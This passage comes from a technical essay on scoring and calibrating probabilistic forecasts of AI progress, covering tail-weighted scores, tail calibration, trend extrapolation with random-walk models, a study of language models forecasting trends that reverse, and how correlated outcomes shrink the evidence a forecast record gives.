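| Perfect | 0.46 | 1.22 | 0.96 | 2.30 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.42 | 1.48 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 5.90 | 0.79 | 1.88 |

The extremist does far worse than the other forecasters over all outcomes, but has the best result on both scores for the top 5% of outcomes. Most high outcomes here are partly luck, which no forecaster can predict. When the outcome is 2, the perfect forecast is centred on 0.67 on average, so it looks too low in the cases that attract attention.

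Selecting cases by their outcome also makes a proper score improper. If only outcomes above a threshold count, forecasters get their best expected score by putting all their probability above it, since their forecasts aren't scored when the outcome is lower. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) likewise shows that sorting forecasts by outcome is enough to bias the evaluation. The effect depends on how predictable the quantity is, and when most of the variation is predictable, the perfect forecaster scores best even on the extreme cases.

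Real data can give equally misleading results. Lerch and colleagues compared four models of US inflation from 1985 to 2011. When they scored only the roughly 10% of quarters with the highest inflation, all four seemed to predict inflation better four quarters ahead than for the current quarter.

Reviews of AI progress that start from a list of surprises can make a forecaster who always predicts high look skilled. In the AI Digest survey of 2025, the outcomes furthest above the median forecasts were revenue, Cybench and OSWorld. A forecaster who raised every median by 30%, capping percentage scores at 100%, would have been closer than the median on all three, and would look good in a review limited to them. On the other three AI quantities, SWE-bench Verified, RE-Bench and FrontierMath, the same forecaster would have been further away than the median.

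Such a review also leaves out predicted jumps that didn't happen, because nobody lists those as surprises. Evaluators can avoid this by choosing the questions before the outcomes are known, as AI Digest did for its survey, and then scoring all of them. They can also safely select cases by the forecast, for example by collecting every case where a forecaster gave at least a 10% chance of a large jump and counting how many jumps occurred.

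### Scores weighted towards the tail

An evaluator can emphasise extremes without discarding the other cases. The threshold-weighted CRPS adds a weight w(x) to the usual integral:

∫ w(x)[F(x) − 1{y ≤ x}]² dx.

The evaluator can focus on the upper tail by setting w(x) to 1 at or above a threshold r and to 0 below it. The score is still proper because the weight depends on the thresholds, not on the outcome. Exaggerating the chance of extreme values worsens a forecaster's score even when the outcome is ordinary.

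The log score has two corresponding versions. The censored likelihood score is −ln f(y) if the outcome is above r and −ln F(r) if it isn't, so it tests both the chance of passing r and the shape beyond it. The conditional likelihood score is −ln{f(y)/[1 − F(r)]} above r and zero below, so it tests only the shape. With r = 2, the earlier normal and t forecasts score as follows:

| Score | Outcome 0, normal | Outcome 0, t | Outcome 4, normal | Outcome 4, t |
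| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold-weighted CRPS | 0.0001 | 0.0028 | 1.98 | 1.87 |
| Censored likelihood | 0.02 | 0.07 | 8.92 | 4.69 |
| Conditional likelihood | 0 | 0 | 5.14 | 2.03 |

Lerch and colleagues ran a simulation in which the extremist again came last on all three weighted scores, but they found little evidence that weighting makes it easier to identify the better forecast. When one of two forecasts is correct, the most powerful test is the likelihood-ratio test, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma. This test compares the forecasters' ordinary log scores, so weighting discards useful evidence.

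High thresholds can favour the worse forecast. In one experiment, Lerch and colleagues drew 100 outcomes from a distribution with a heavy upper tail. They compared a normal forecast with a better one, an equal mixture of the normal and the true distribution. As the threshold rose, tests based on the threshold-weighted CRPS and the censored likelihood favoured the normal forecast more often. If no outcome passes the threshold, these scores only penalize probability in the tail, so the forecast with the thinner tail scores better. An evaluator with a few dozen AI forecasts and a threshold chosen to capture rare jumps will often have no outcomes above it.

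### What no proper score can settle

Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove two limits on scoring tail forecasts. The first applies when forecasters report a single number describing the tail, such as the extreme value index, which is larger for heavier tails. A quantity is elicitable if some score makes its true value the unique best report on average, as squared error does for the mean. Neither the extreme value index of heavy-tailed distributions nor the highest possible value of a bounded quantity is elicitable.

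Both are what Brehmer and Strokorb call max-functionals. The value of a max-functional for any mixture of two distributions is the larger of its values for the two. Even a 1% share of a heavier-tailed distribution dominates the far tail of the mixture and so determines the index.

This rules out a suitable score because of what happens when one distribution is gradually mixed with another that has a different index. The expected difference in score between reporting the first index and reporting the second changes linearly with the second distribution's share of the mixture. The first report is better at the start and the second is better at the end, so the two tie at some mixture. One of them is the true index of that mixture, so the truth isn't the unique best report.

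The second limit applies to full distributions. Under any proper score with finite expected values, an allowed forecast can have an expected score arbitrarily close to that of the true distribution G even though its tail isn't equivalent to G's. This holds whenever the set of allowed forecasts includes G, a forecast with a heavier tail than G, and all mixtures of the set's members. Two tails are equivalent if they have the same upper limit and the ratio of their probabilities converges to a positive, finite number.

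The proof mixes a little of the heavier-tailed forecast into G. If outcomes are standard normal and a forecaster uses a mixture of 99% normal and 1% t with 3 degrees of freedom, the expected CRPS worsens by about one millionth and the expected log score by at most 0.01. But the forecast chance of an outcome above 6 rises from one in a billion to about one in 22,000.

The true distribution still has the best expected score under a proper scoring rule, but its lead can be too small to detect with any realistic amount of data. Brehmer and Strokorb also note that users often need something less extreme than a tail index, such as a high quantile, which is elicitable. For AI, a user may want the 95% quantile of next year's largest training run or the probability that it passes a regulatory limit. The pinball loss can evaluate the quantile forecast and the Brier score the probability forecast, although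 rare events still require many cases.

### Tail calibration

Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, show that combining several proper scores doesn't escape the second limit. They propose checking the calibration of the tail directly, in two parts:

- **Occurrence.** For a high threshold t, divide the number of outcomes above t by the sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding it, Σ[1 − Fᵢ(t)]. The ratio should be close to 1.
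- **Severity.** For each outcome above t, compute the excess PIT, [F(y) − F(t)] / [1 − F(t)], which locates the outcome within the part of the forecast above t. These values should be uniform between 0 and 1.

A forecast is probabilistically tail calibrated if both conditions hold in the limit as t approaches the highest possible outcome. In practice, the evaluator checks several high thresholds.

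This method separates the two faulty forecasts that looked identical in a ten-bin histogram. With t at each forecast's 90% quantile, both have an occurrence ratio of 1.45. But 35% of the thin-tailed forecast's excess PITs are above 0.9, compared with 19% for the forecast that is merely too narrow and 10% for a correct one.

A uniform PIT histogram doesn't guarantee a calibrated tail. Allen and colleagues use the unfocused forecaster's method, in which opposite errors cancel in the histogram, to predict outcomes that are uniform between 0 and 1. The forecasts give outcomes above 0.9 an average probability of 30%, but only 10% of outcomes are that high. A forecast can also have a calibrated tail while being miscalibrated in the middle.

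Allen and colleagues tested the method on one-day-ahead rainfall forecasts for 112 weather stations in central Europe. They compared two statistical corrections of the raw forecasts, which differed mainly in the assumed shape of the distribution. The logistic version had a CRPS about 1% better than the generalized extreme value version, so an evaluator who looked only at the CRPS would have picked it. But its tails were far too thin, so it understated heavy rain. Only the generalized extreme value version passed the graphical checks of the tail.

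The rainfall study used 81,548 forecasts with outcomes, and its highest threshold, 15 millimetres, was at roughly the 99.5th percentile of past rainfall. That leaves around 400 cases above the threshold. Even with that many cases, the formal tests gave mixed results for the better version. At 15 millimetres, its excess PITs were consistent with uniformity (p = 0.83), but its occurrence ratio differed from 1 at the 5% level (p = 0.04). The tests also assumed independent cases, but cases from neighbouring weather stations aren't independent.

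No record of AI forecasts is nearly this large. Among 69 questions, a calibrated forecaster would expect 0.35 outcomes above the 99.5% quantile. An evaluator can still check how often outcomes pass a less extreme threshold, set at a quantile of each forecast because the questions have different units. In the lower tail of Prieto's record, 14 PITs were below 0.10 where 6.9 would be expected, a ratio of 2.0. This ratio is weaker evidence than it looks, because six of the 14 came from questions about paper counts, which were all affected by the same slowdown.

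## Forecasts that extend a trend

Many AI forecasts start from a growth rate. For example, a forecaster finds that a quantity has grown about fourfold a year, extends the trend line and draws an uncertainty band around it. Choosing the width of the band is harder than extending the line. Forecasters often make the band too narrow because they leave out future shocks or their own uncertainty about the growth rate.

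### From a growth rate to a distribution

The simplest model that includes both sources of uncertainty is a random walk with drift. If y is the logarithm of the quantity, then in each period

yₜ − yₜ₋₁ = μ + nₜ,

where μ is the drift, or average growth, and nₜ is a random shock. The shocks are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. They are also permanent. After a bad year, the quantity resumes its usual growth from a lower level and has no tendency to catch up.

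A forecaster who has seen m past changes estimates μ by their average, μ̂. This equals the last value minus the first, divided by m, so the values in between don't matter. The median forecast for h steps ahead is the latest value plus hμ̂, and its error is

h(μ − μ̂) + (nₜ₊₁ + … + nₜ₊ₕ).

An average of m independent shocks has variance σ²/m, so the first part has variance h²σ²/m. The second part is a sum of h shocks, with variance hσ². Past and future shocks are independent, so the variances add up to

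σ²(h + h²/m).

*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) uses this formula to forecast technology costs. With six past changes and a forecast four steps ahead, the standard deviation of the error is 2.58σ. A forecaster who treated the growth rate as known would calculate 2.0σ. The growth-rate term rises with the square of the horizon, and it equals the shock term when the horizon is as long as the period the data cover.

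The forecaster also has to estimate σ. If the estimate is σ̂, the forecast error divided by σ̂√(h + h²/m) follows a Student t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. With six past changes, the central 80% interval extends 1.48 times σ̂√(h + h²/m) on each side of the median, and the 95% interval extends 2.57 times. A normal distribution would give multipliers of 1.28 and 1.96.

Suppose a quantity has grown fourfold a year on average over six years, and the yearly changes have a standard deviation of 0.2 in base-10 logarithms, a factor of about 1.6. The median forecast for four years ahead is 256 times the present level. The 80% interval is 44 to 1,480 times the present level if the calculation allows for uncertainty in the growth rate and standard deviation, and 79 to 830 times if it treats both as known.

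### A straight line with independent errors

A more familiar method is to fit a straight line to the logarithms and treat the deviations from it as independent. This suits a quantity that follows a smooth path and is measured with noise. If shocks persist, the forecast intervals are too narrow.

The table assumes that the quantity is really a random walk and that the forecaster has seven observations, which give six changes. All values are multiples of σ. The fourth column uses the average residual variance of a line fitted to seven points of a random walk. This variance is only 0.6σ² because the line follows the walk's movements.

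| Steps ahead | Random walk, growth rate estimated | Random walk, growth rate treated as known | Spread that the line implies | Actual spread of the line's errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.31 |
| 4 | 2.58 | 2.00 | 1.32 | 2.76 |
| 12 | 6.00 | 3.46 | 2.35 | 6.25 |

Four steps ahead, the line's intervals are less than half as wide as they should be. Over many independent series, their PIT histogram would have a deep U shape, close to that of the half-width forecast in the earlier table, whose 80% intervals contained only 48% of outcomes. Mistakenly treating the growth rate as known produces a shallower U that deepens with the horizon. If σ is known, these nominal 80% intervals contain 68% of outcomes at four steps and 54% at twelve.

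Straight-line forecasts also start from the line rather than from the latest value. If shocks persist and the latest value is above the line, the next outcome will probably be above it too. An evaluator can check for this by splitting short-horizon forecasts into those made when the latest value was above the line and those made when it was below. The PIT histogram should slope upward in the first group and downward in the second.

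The opposite mistake is to use a random walk for a quantity whose deviations from the trend are temporary. With six past changes and a horizon of four, the intervals are nearly twice as wide as they should be, and the histogram has a hump.

These shapes appear only across many separate series. Forecasts for the next four years from a single fit share the same error in the growth rate, so their PITs tend to fall on the same side of 0.5. One series can therefore produce a histogram crowded at one end even if the method is sound.

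### Testing the formula on technology costs

A short series can't show whether its forecast intervals have the right width, so Farmer and Lafond pooled forecast errors from many series. They used cost or price records for products including transistors, solar panels, beer and industrial chemicals, mostly from a database created at the Santa Fe Institute. They kept the 53 of 66 technologies whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. The series were 8 to 79 years long.

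They then made hindcasts, which are retrospective forecasts that use only the data available at an earlier date. For each technology and each possible starting year, they estimated the growth rate from the five yearly changes up to that year and forecast every later year in the record. This produced 6,391 forecasts with horizons of up to 20 years.

Raw errors from different technologies aren't comparable, since the price of computer memory varies far more than the price of milk. Dividing each error by σ̂√(h + h²/m) normalises it. If the model is right, the normalised errors follow the same Student t distribution for every technology and horizon, so an evaluator can pool them.

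The forecasts overlap heavily, so standard significance tests can't be used. Farmer and Lafond instead simulated many artificial data sets with the same number and length of series, ran the same hindcasts on each, and compared the resulting errors with those from the real data.

The squared errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but they were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce. Farmer and Lafond explain this by autocorrelation, meaning that part of each year's shock recurs in the next:

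nₜ = vₜ + θvₜ₋₁,

where the v are independent. For long horizons and long histories, this multiplies the error variance by about (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²). Setting θ to 0.63 multiplies it by 1.9, and the model then matched the size of the errors at horizons from 1 to 20 years. The shape of the error distribution also passed three versions of a test, with p-values from 0.16 to 0.21. A θ of 0.25, which is the average from estimates on the separate series, failed all three (p between 0.001 and 0.011).

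The match in size is weaker evidence than it looks, because Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 to produce it. The better evidence is that one value worked at 20 horizons and that the shape was right. The gap between 0.63 and 0.25 also suggests that something besides autocorrelation may have enlarged the errors, such as growth rates that changed over time. Farmer and Lafond also used the complete records to select the 53 technologies. A forecaster at the time couldn't have known which costs would keep falling, and the excluded group includes nuclear electricity, whose cost rose.

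Their forecast for solar panels shows how much these choices affect the tail. Using 33 yearly changes, with an average fall of 0.10 a year in the natural log of cost and a σ̂ of 0.15, they estimate a chance of about 5% that panels will cost more in 2030 than in 2013. Assuming independent shocks would reduce this to 1.3%, and also treating the growth rate as known would reduce it to 0.3%.

They also found that technologies that improved faster did so less steadily. The standard deviation of a technology's yearly changes in cost was roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times its yearly rate of improvement, both in natural logarithms. DNA sequencing improved fastest. Its log cost fell by 0.84 a year with a standard deviation of 0.83, so a typical shock multiplied or divided the cost by 2.3. A quantity growing fourfold a year has a rate of 1.39, well beyond the range of these data. If the relationship held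 that far out, a typical yearly shock would multiply or divide the quantity by about three.

### Forecasting from effort instead of time

A forecaster can also tie progress to a cause such as investment or production. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, tested the best-known rule of this kind, which says that a product's cost falls by a constant percentage with each doubling of its cumulative production. In their version, each year's change in log cost is proportional to that year's change in log cumulative production, plus a shock. The error variance is

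σ²[h + (total future growth)² / (sum of squared past growth)],

where growth means the yearly change in log cumulative production. If that growth is constant, the formula reduces to the earlier one, h + h²/m.

In hindcasts on 51 of the technologies, the production-based method did only slightly better than extending the trend in time, even though it used the true future production figures. The two methods usually missed in the same direction by similar amounts, because cumulative production grew so smoothly that it gave almost the same information as the date.

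The same problem would affect forecasts of AI capability based on training compute. As long as compute grows at a steady rate, past data can hardly distinguish the effect of compute from the effect of time. If compute growth slowed, forecasts based on compute would differ from forecasts based on time, but the forecaster would also have to predict the slowdown. Lafond and colleagues avoided having to predict production by using known production figures.

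Lafond and colleagues' method of reading the PIT histogram is useful for other forecasts too. When the history is short and the shocks are autocorrelated, normalised errors don't exactly follow a Student t distribution, so the histogram isn't flat even if the model is true. The researchers therefore simulated data from the model and drew bands showing where the histogram should lie. The real errors were compatible with those bands.

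For this check they set the autocorrelation to 0.19, the average across technologies after leaving out extreme estimates. Fitting it to the error distribution would have given about 0.4. At long horizons, intervals based on Farmer and Lafond's 0.63 are about 18% wider than those based on 0.19. Once the horizon is as long as the history, estimating the growth rate instead of treating it as known makes a bigger difference than that.

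### How much history to use

If the growth rate is constant, a forecaster should use all the data, because a longer history (a larger m) reduces the h²/m term. If the rate changes, old data bias the estimate towards a rate that no longer applies. For technology costs, Farmer and Lafond found that errors kept falling as they lengthened the history from 4 to 16 years, roughly as expected if growth rates were constant.

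METR's 50% time horizon is the length of software task that AI systems complete half the time. In January 2026, fits to METR's data gave three quite different doubling times for this horizon, depending on the start date of the fit. The last column of the table shows what a 12-hour time horizon would become after a year of growth at each rate.

| Start of the fit | Doubling time | Growth per year | Time horizon a year later |
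| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | about 196 days | 3.6 times | 44 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 7 times | 83 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 206 hours |

After one year the highest forecast is 4.7 times the lowest, and after two years it is 22 times the lowest. An interval calculated from any one of these fits leaves out the uncertainty about which fit to use.

The random walk gives a rough idea of whether chance could explain the difference. If the growth rate never changed, the difference between the average over the last two years and the average over all seven would have a standard deviation of σ√(1/2 − 1/7), or 0.60σ. The observed difference, in natural logarithms, is 1.55. For that to be within two standard deviations, a typical yearly shock would have to multiply or divide the time horizon by about 3.7. Smaller shocks would point to a real acceleration. However, picking 2024 as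 the starting year after seeing the data makes a difference of this size more likely to appear by chance, so the calculation overstates the evidence for acceleration.

A forecaster can include this uncertainty by mixing the forecasts. Weighting the three growth rates equally gives a median of about sevenfold growth a year. Disagreement between the rates then adds a standard deviation equal to a factor of 1.9 after one year and 3.6 after two, before any shocks. The weights are a matter of judgement, but so is using only the most recent fit, which gives it a weight of 100%.

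### A hindcast of AI capability

Ho and colleagues made a hindcast of AI capabilities. They combined 1,324 results, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into one capability score per model. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65. A forecaster who extended the straight-line trend in the best score at the start of September 2024 would have made slightly low predictions for the following year. Ho and colleagues attribute this error to the arrival of reasoning models.

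The main text gives neither the size of the miss nor a coverage figure, so readers can't tell whether an interval around the forecast would have been wide enough. Ho and colleagues deliberately chose a date close to the worst moment for such a forecast, because the first reasoning models appeared just afterwards. A fuller test would repeat the hindcast from many dates, each time re-estimating the scores from the benchmark results then available, since each model's score depends on the results of the others.

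They fit the best scores with a line that bends once, in April 2024. Its slope is 0.352 a year before the bend and 0.689 afterwards. A forecast that kept the old slope would fall behind by about a third of a unit each year. Under their conversion from capability scores to METR time horizons, each year's shortfall is an error of a factor of 3.5 in task length.

Such a bend is hard to detect in time. In simulations with moderate noise, their method detected a doubling of the growth rate within two or three months if the change affected every model. But when the growth rate had not changed, it still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. A forecaster who dropped the older data at every such signal would often do so when the trend had not changed.

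Ho and colleagues also extend the trend forward. They estimate growth of 0.55 units a year over the whole period (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67) and forecast a time horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028 (95% interval 2.6 to 30 weeks). Adding three years of growth at 0.45 or 0.67 units a year to GPT-5's score, then converting the results to time horizons, reproduces both limits of the forecast interval. The interval therefore seems to reflect uncertainty about the growth rate alone.

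Future shocks would widen the forecast interval considerably. Yearly shocks with a standard deviation of only 0.1 units would add a standard deviation of 0.17 after three years, about as much as the uncertainty in the growth rate. Converting capability scores to task length adds more uncertainty, because the scores explain only 85% of the variation in log time horizons.

### Language models and growth that reverses

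All these methods assume that growth will continue at roughly its past rate. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) tested how language models forecast quantities that grow quickly and may then fall. None of their series are AI quantities, but their results are relevant to using a language model to extend a trend and to scoring the forecasts it produces.

Their main test used games of Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which civilisations compete. Each language model read a report on a game in progress and forecast quantities such as a civilisation's treasury, territory and population at seven horizons. It gave the 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% quantiles, and the researchers joined these into a CDF to compute the CRPS. They then compared each model's average score with its place on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In the correlations below, a positive number means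 more capable models forecast better.

Across 28 models, the rank correlation between capability and forecasting performance was +0.67 at the shortest horizon and −0.42 (95% interval −0.72 to −0.02) at the longest, where more capable models tended to do worse. On yes-or-no questions about the same games, scored with the Brier score, the correlation was +0.45.

The format of the questions doesn't explain the contrast. For the four quantities most prone to decline, Merrill and colleagues converted the quantile forecasts into yes-or-no forecasts of whether the outcome would exceed the typical value across games. The Brier scores of these derived forecasts correlated with capability at +0.50, while the CRPS of the original forecasts correlated with it at −0.51.

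Merrill and colleagues looked for the cause with simulated epidemics. Each of 50 series showed 60 days of accelerating infections, followed by an intervention that slowed transmission and brought cases down. Forecasts extended up to 210 days ahead. The correlation was −0.62 in these series and +0.61 in a control with linear growth and a similar drop. An appendix describes the control's correlation as null, which conflicts with the +0.61, but the linear series don't show the reversal in either case. A permanent drop after linear growth also gave a positive correlation, +0.70. The researchers conclude that the effect requires both accelerating growth and a break.

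Similar reversals appeared in real data on COVID-19 (−0.54), American house prices (−0.67) and hyperinflation (−0.59). For measles in the United States between 1928 and 1962, the correlation fell from +0.64 at two weeks to −0.41 at 20 weeks. Influenza, whose outbreaks rose less steeply, showed no reversal.

### The 90% quantile

Merrill and colleagues trace the effect to the upper tail. For the game quantities prone to decline, the correlation between capability and pinball loss at the 90% quantile went from +0.78 at the shortest horizon to −0.57 at the longest. The correlation at the 10% quantile changed little.

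At the longest horizon, the models' 90% quantiles were generally too low, with only 61% of outcomes falling below them on average. For measles at 16 weeks, the average was just 21%. In both cases, the more capable models came closer to the correct 90%, which suggests that they were not setting these quantiles too high.

Forecasts can have better coverage but a worse score because coverage depends only on which side of the quantile an outcome falls, while the pinball loss also depends on the distance. Suppose the outcome is 100 cases. A 90% quantile of 50 is too low and has a loss of 45. A 90% quantile of 10,000 is on the correct side but has a loss of 990. A few very large overshoots can therefore outweigh better coverage everywhere else. In the measles data, several fairly capable models, including OpenAI's o4-mini, had an average CRPS above 100,000 cases, while three versions of Mistral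 Large scored around 400 on the same task.

This makes the choice of scale important. Merrill and colleagues compute the CRPS on raw values or on values divided by a typical size for the series. Dividing makes different series comparable, but an overshoot by a factor of 1,000 still gets a penalty roughly 100 times as large as an overshoot by a factor of 10. Computing the CRPS on logarithms of the forecast and outcome would reduce that ratio to about three. In one experiment, Merrill and colleagues took the logarithm of the CRPS itself to compare groups of scores, but that isn't the same as computing the CRPS on logarithms.

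One of their checks suggests that a logarithmic scale could change the result. For measles, they computed Brier scores at nine thresholds, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of outcomes, and more capable models did better at every one. The CRPS adds up Brier scores over all thresholds, so the penalty on capable models must come mainly from thresholds above nearly all the outcomes. This region is very long in raw units. A logarithmic scale weights each threshold x by 1/x, so a stretch of thresholds near 100,000 cases counts a hundredth as much as an equally long stretch near 1,000. On that scale, the negative correlation would probably shrink and might disappear.

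Some of these errors are large even on a logarithmic scale. In forecasting late-1980s prices in Brazil, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform could end the hyperinflation but still extended the trend. Its medians were about seven million times the outcome, an error of nearly seven units in base-10 logarithms.

Merrill and colleagues tested two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, each before and after the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. On 100 simulated epidemics, the larger model's median CRPS at the longest horizon was 680 before this training and about 23,000 after it. The smaller model's median rose from 190 to 230. A few absurd forecasts have little effect on a median, so the damage to the larger model's forecasts extended to typical series.

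Telling the models what they were forecasting had mixed effects. Naming the country and start date changed the COVID-19 correlation from −0.49 to +0.39. But naming the hyperinflations made no difference, even though models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 cases when asked directly about these episodes. A general reminder that the trend might not continue didn't help on COVID-19 or hyperinflation.

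The choice of series also limits what can be concluded about trend forecasts. Merrill and colleagues picked the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation series because the growth had ended, and their simulated epidemics always turn down. Testing only on trends that ended favours low forecasts, which is the forecaster's dilemma in reverse. The measles evidence is stronger because the researchers did not select seasons by severity, but measles outbreaks also peak and decline within the forecast period.

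They did not test series in which accelerating growth continued. On such series, a model that raised its upper quantiles to follow the trend would have scored better than a cautious one, as it would have on METR's time horizons after 2024. A fair test for AI forecasts would fix the list of quantities in advance and keep both those that continued to grow and those that stalled.

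## How much evidence a few overlapping outcomes give

A calibrated forecaster expects 18 of 20 independent outcomes to fall inside their 90% intervals. The observed share has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 20), or 6.7 percentage points, and there is about a 13% chance that 16 or fewer outcomes fall inside. So 80% coverage on 20 outcomes is weak evidence of overconfidence.

A test's power is the chance that it detects a real fault. The table gives the power of two tests against forecasts that are half or three-quarters as wide as they should be. The coverage test counts outcomes outside the 90% intervals. It rejects the forecaster at 3 or more misses out of 5, 4 out of 10, 5 out of 20 or 10 out of 50, which a calibrated forecaster would reach less than 5% of the time. The other test adds up the squared normal scores, which are large when outcomes fall far from the centre of the forecast.

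| Independent outcomes | Standard error of 90% coverage | Half width: coverage test | Half width: squared scores | Quarter too narrow: coverage test | Quarter too narrow: squared scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 13.4 points | 34% | 74% | 7% | 28% |
| 10 | 9.5 points | 65% | 92% | 15% | 41% |
| 20 | 6.7 points | 96% | 99% | 45% | 61% |
| 50 | 4.2 points | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 67% | 89% |

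Twenty independent outcomes are enough to detect forecasts that are half as wide as they should be, but the milder fault still goes undetected about half the time. The squared scores do better because they use how far off each outcome was, not just whether it was a miss. But computing them requires exact PITs, not just quartiles.

Intervals that are too wide are harder to detect from coverage than intervals that are too narrow. If all 20 outcomes fall inside their 90% intervals, the forecaster may still be calibrated, since a calibrated forecaster would achieve this 12% of the time. A perfect record is significant at the 5% level only with 29 or more outcomes.

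All these figures assume independent outcomes, and few records of AI forecasts contain even 20 of those.

### Shared months and shared events

Suppose that every month someone forecasts a quantity's value one year ahead. Two successive forecasts share eleven of their twelve months, so if the quantity follows a random walk, their errors have a correlation of 11/12. The average error over five years of such forecasts, 60 in all, varies about as much as the average of five independent errors. For two years of monthly forecasts, the equivalent number of independent errors is about 2.4.

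*Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) defines calibration at a horizon of h steps in a way that allows for this overlap. Each PIT must be uniform given the PITs already known at the time of the forecast. The definition doesn't restrict how PITs less than h steps apart depend on each other.

A single unexpected event can also affect forecasts of several different quantities. The o3 announcement that raised the FrontierMath record during the AI Digest survey also raised the record on SWE-bench Verified from 55.0% to 71.7%, though RE-Bench only moved from 0.60 to 0.61. Epoch AI notes that scores on the survey's five benchmarks are quite correlated across models, perhaps because they reflect the same underlying capability.

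If every pair among n outcomes has the same correlation ρ, their average is as informative as

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent outcomes. With 20 questions and a correlation of 0.3, this is 3.0, and the standard error of 90% coverage rises from 6.7 points to 17. Adding questions of the same kind hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, or 3.3 here.

### One PIT per series

The table groups the listed PITs of Prieto's 32 benchmark questions into their 13 series. A high PIT means progress was faster than forecast.

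| Series | June 2021 | January 2022 | February 2023 | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PASCAL-Context | 0.95 | | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| COCO | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| ImageNet | 0.83 | 0.92 | | 0.88 |
| One Billion Word | | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Cityscapes | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| WikiText-103 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Image classification index | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| miniImageNet | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
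| SuperGLUE | 0.51 | | | 0.51 |
| Object detection index | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| SQuAD2.0 | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| WikiSQL | 0.50 | | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The 13 means have a standard deviation of 0.28, close to the 0.29 of a single uniform PIT. If PITs within a series were independent and uniform, the standard deviation would be about 0.19. Asking about the same benchmark again therefore seems to have added little new information.

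The average of the 13 means is 0.62, almost the same as the 0.63 from all 32 questions, but its standard error is 0.077 instead of 0.051. This puts the average 1.5 standard errors above 0.5, compared with 2.5 for all 32 questions, and the 95% interval runs from 0.45 to 0.79. Chance alone would produce a gap from 0.5 this large, in either direction, about 15% of the time. With the corrections for entries that conflict with their quartiles, the average is 0.58 and this probability is 36%.

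The result also depends heavily on Montezuma's Revenge, whose two zeros are partly artefacts. Leaving that series out lowers the two probabilities to about 2% and 12%. Dropping a series after seeing the results is a poor way to reach significance, but the size of the change shows how little can be concluded from 13 series. The series also aren't fully independent, since seven of them involve recognising or labelling images.

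The ten compute questions rest on five series. Their average is 0.25, and a calibrated forecaster's average would be at least that far from 0.5 about 7% of the time, or 11% after the corrections. Treating all ten questions as independent made the claim that forecasters overestimated compute look much stronger.

### Resampling series and testing in sequence

Averaging within each series gives a benchmark with one question the same weight as a benchmark with three. A cluster bootstrap avoids this. The evaluator draws 13 series at random with replacement, keeps all the questions from each, computes the mean PIT and repeats this several thousand times. The spread of these means estimates the standard error. By a common approximation, it is about 0.067 for the benchmark questions, so the pooled mean of 0.63 would be 1.9 standard errors above 0.5.

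For overlapping forecasts of a single quantity, a block bootstrap resamples runs of consecutive forecasts. Each run should be at least as long as the forecast horizon. Two years of monthly forecasts with a one-year horizon contain only two such runs that don't overlap, which is too few for resampling to be informative.

Bootstrap confidence intervals tend to be too narrow in small samples, because resampling the observed scores can't show how bad an unobserved one might be. Metaculus' *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking and Beyond* applies a bootstrap and a t-test to the scores of forecasting bots, programs that use language models to answer questions. For a bot with the equivalent of five questions, the t-test gave a 95% interval from −115 to 130, and the bootstrap gave one from −4 to 10.

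An evaluator can instead keep an ordinary test and correct its standard error for the correlation between forecasts less than one horizon apart. In the example with five years of monthly forecasts, the correction raises the standard error of the mean PIT from 0.037 to about 0.12. The evaluator has to estimate the correlations from the same record, so the correction is also unreliable when there are few outcomes.

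All these methods require the evaluator to decide in advance when to run the test. Someone who checks a forecaster's PITs every month and stops at the first result significant at the 5% level will find faults in perfect forecasts far more than 5% of the time. Waiting until the end can miss real faults, because opposite errors in different months can partly cancel.

Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel propose tests that an evaluator can check after every outcome. They use e-values, which are never negative and average at most 1 if the forecasts are calibrated. The idea is easiest to follow as a bet:

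1. A sceptic starts with a stake of 1 and chooses a density over the range from 0 to 1, with more weight where the next PIT seems likely to fall.
2. When the outcome is known, the stake is multiplied by the density at the PIT.
3. The sceptic chooses a new density and bets the whole stake again.

If the PITs are uniform, each multiplier averages 1 and the sceptic can't expect a profit. The chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%, so the evaluator can reject calibration as soon as it does. A sceptic who thinks the forecasts are too narrow might choose the U-shaped density 1/[π√(u(1 − u))]. With that density, a PIT of 0.97 multiplies the stake by 1.87 and a PIT of 0.29 multiplies it by 0.70.

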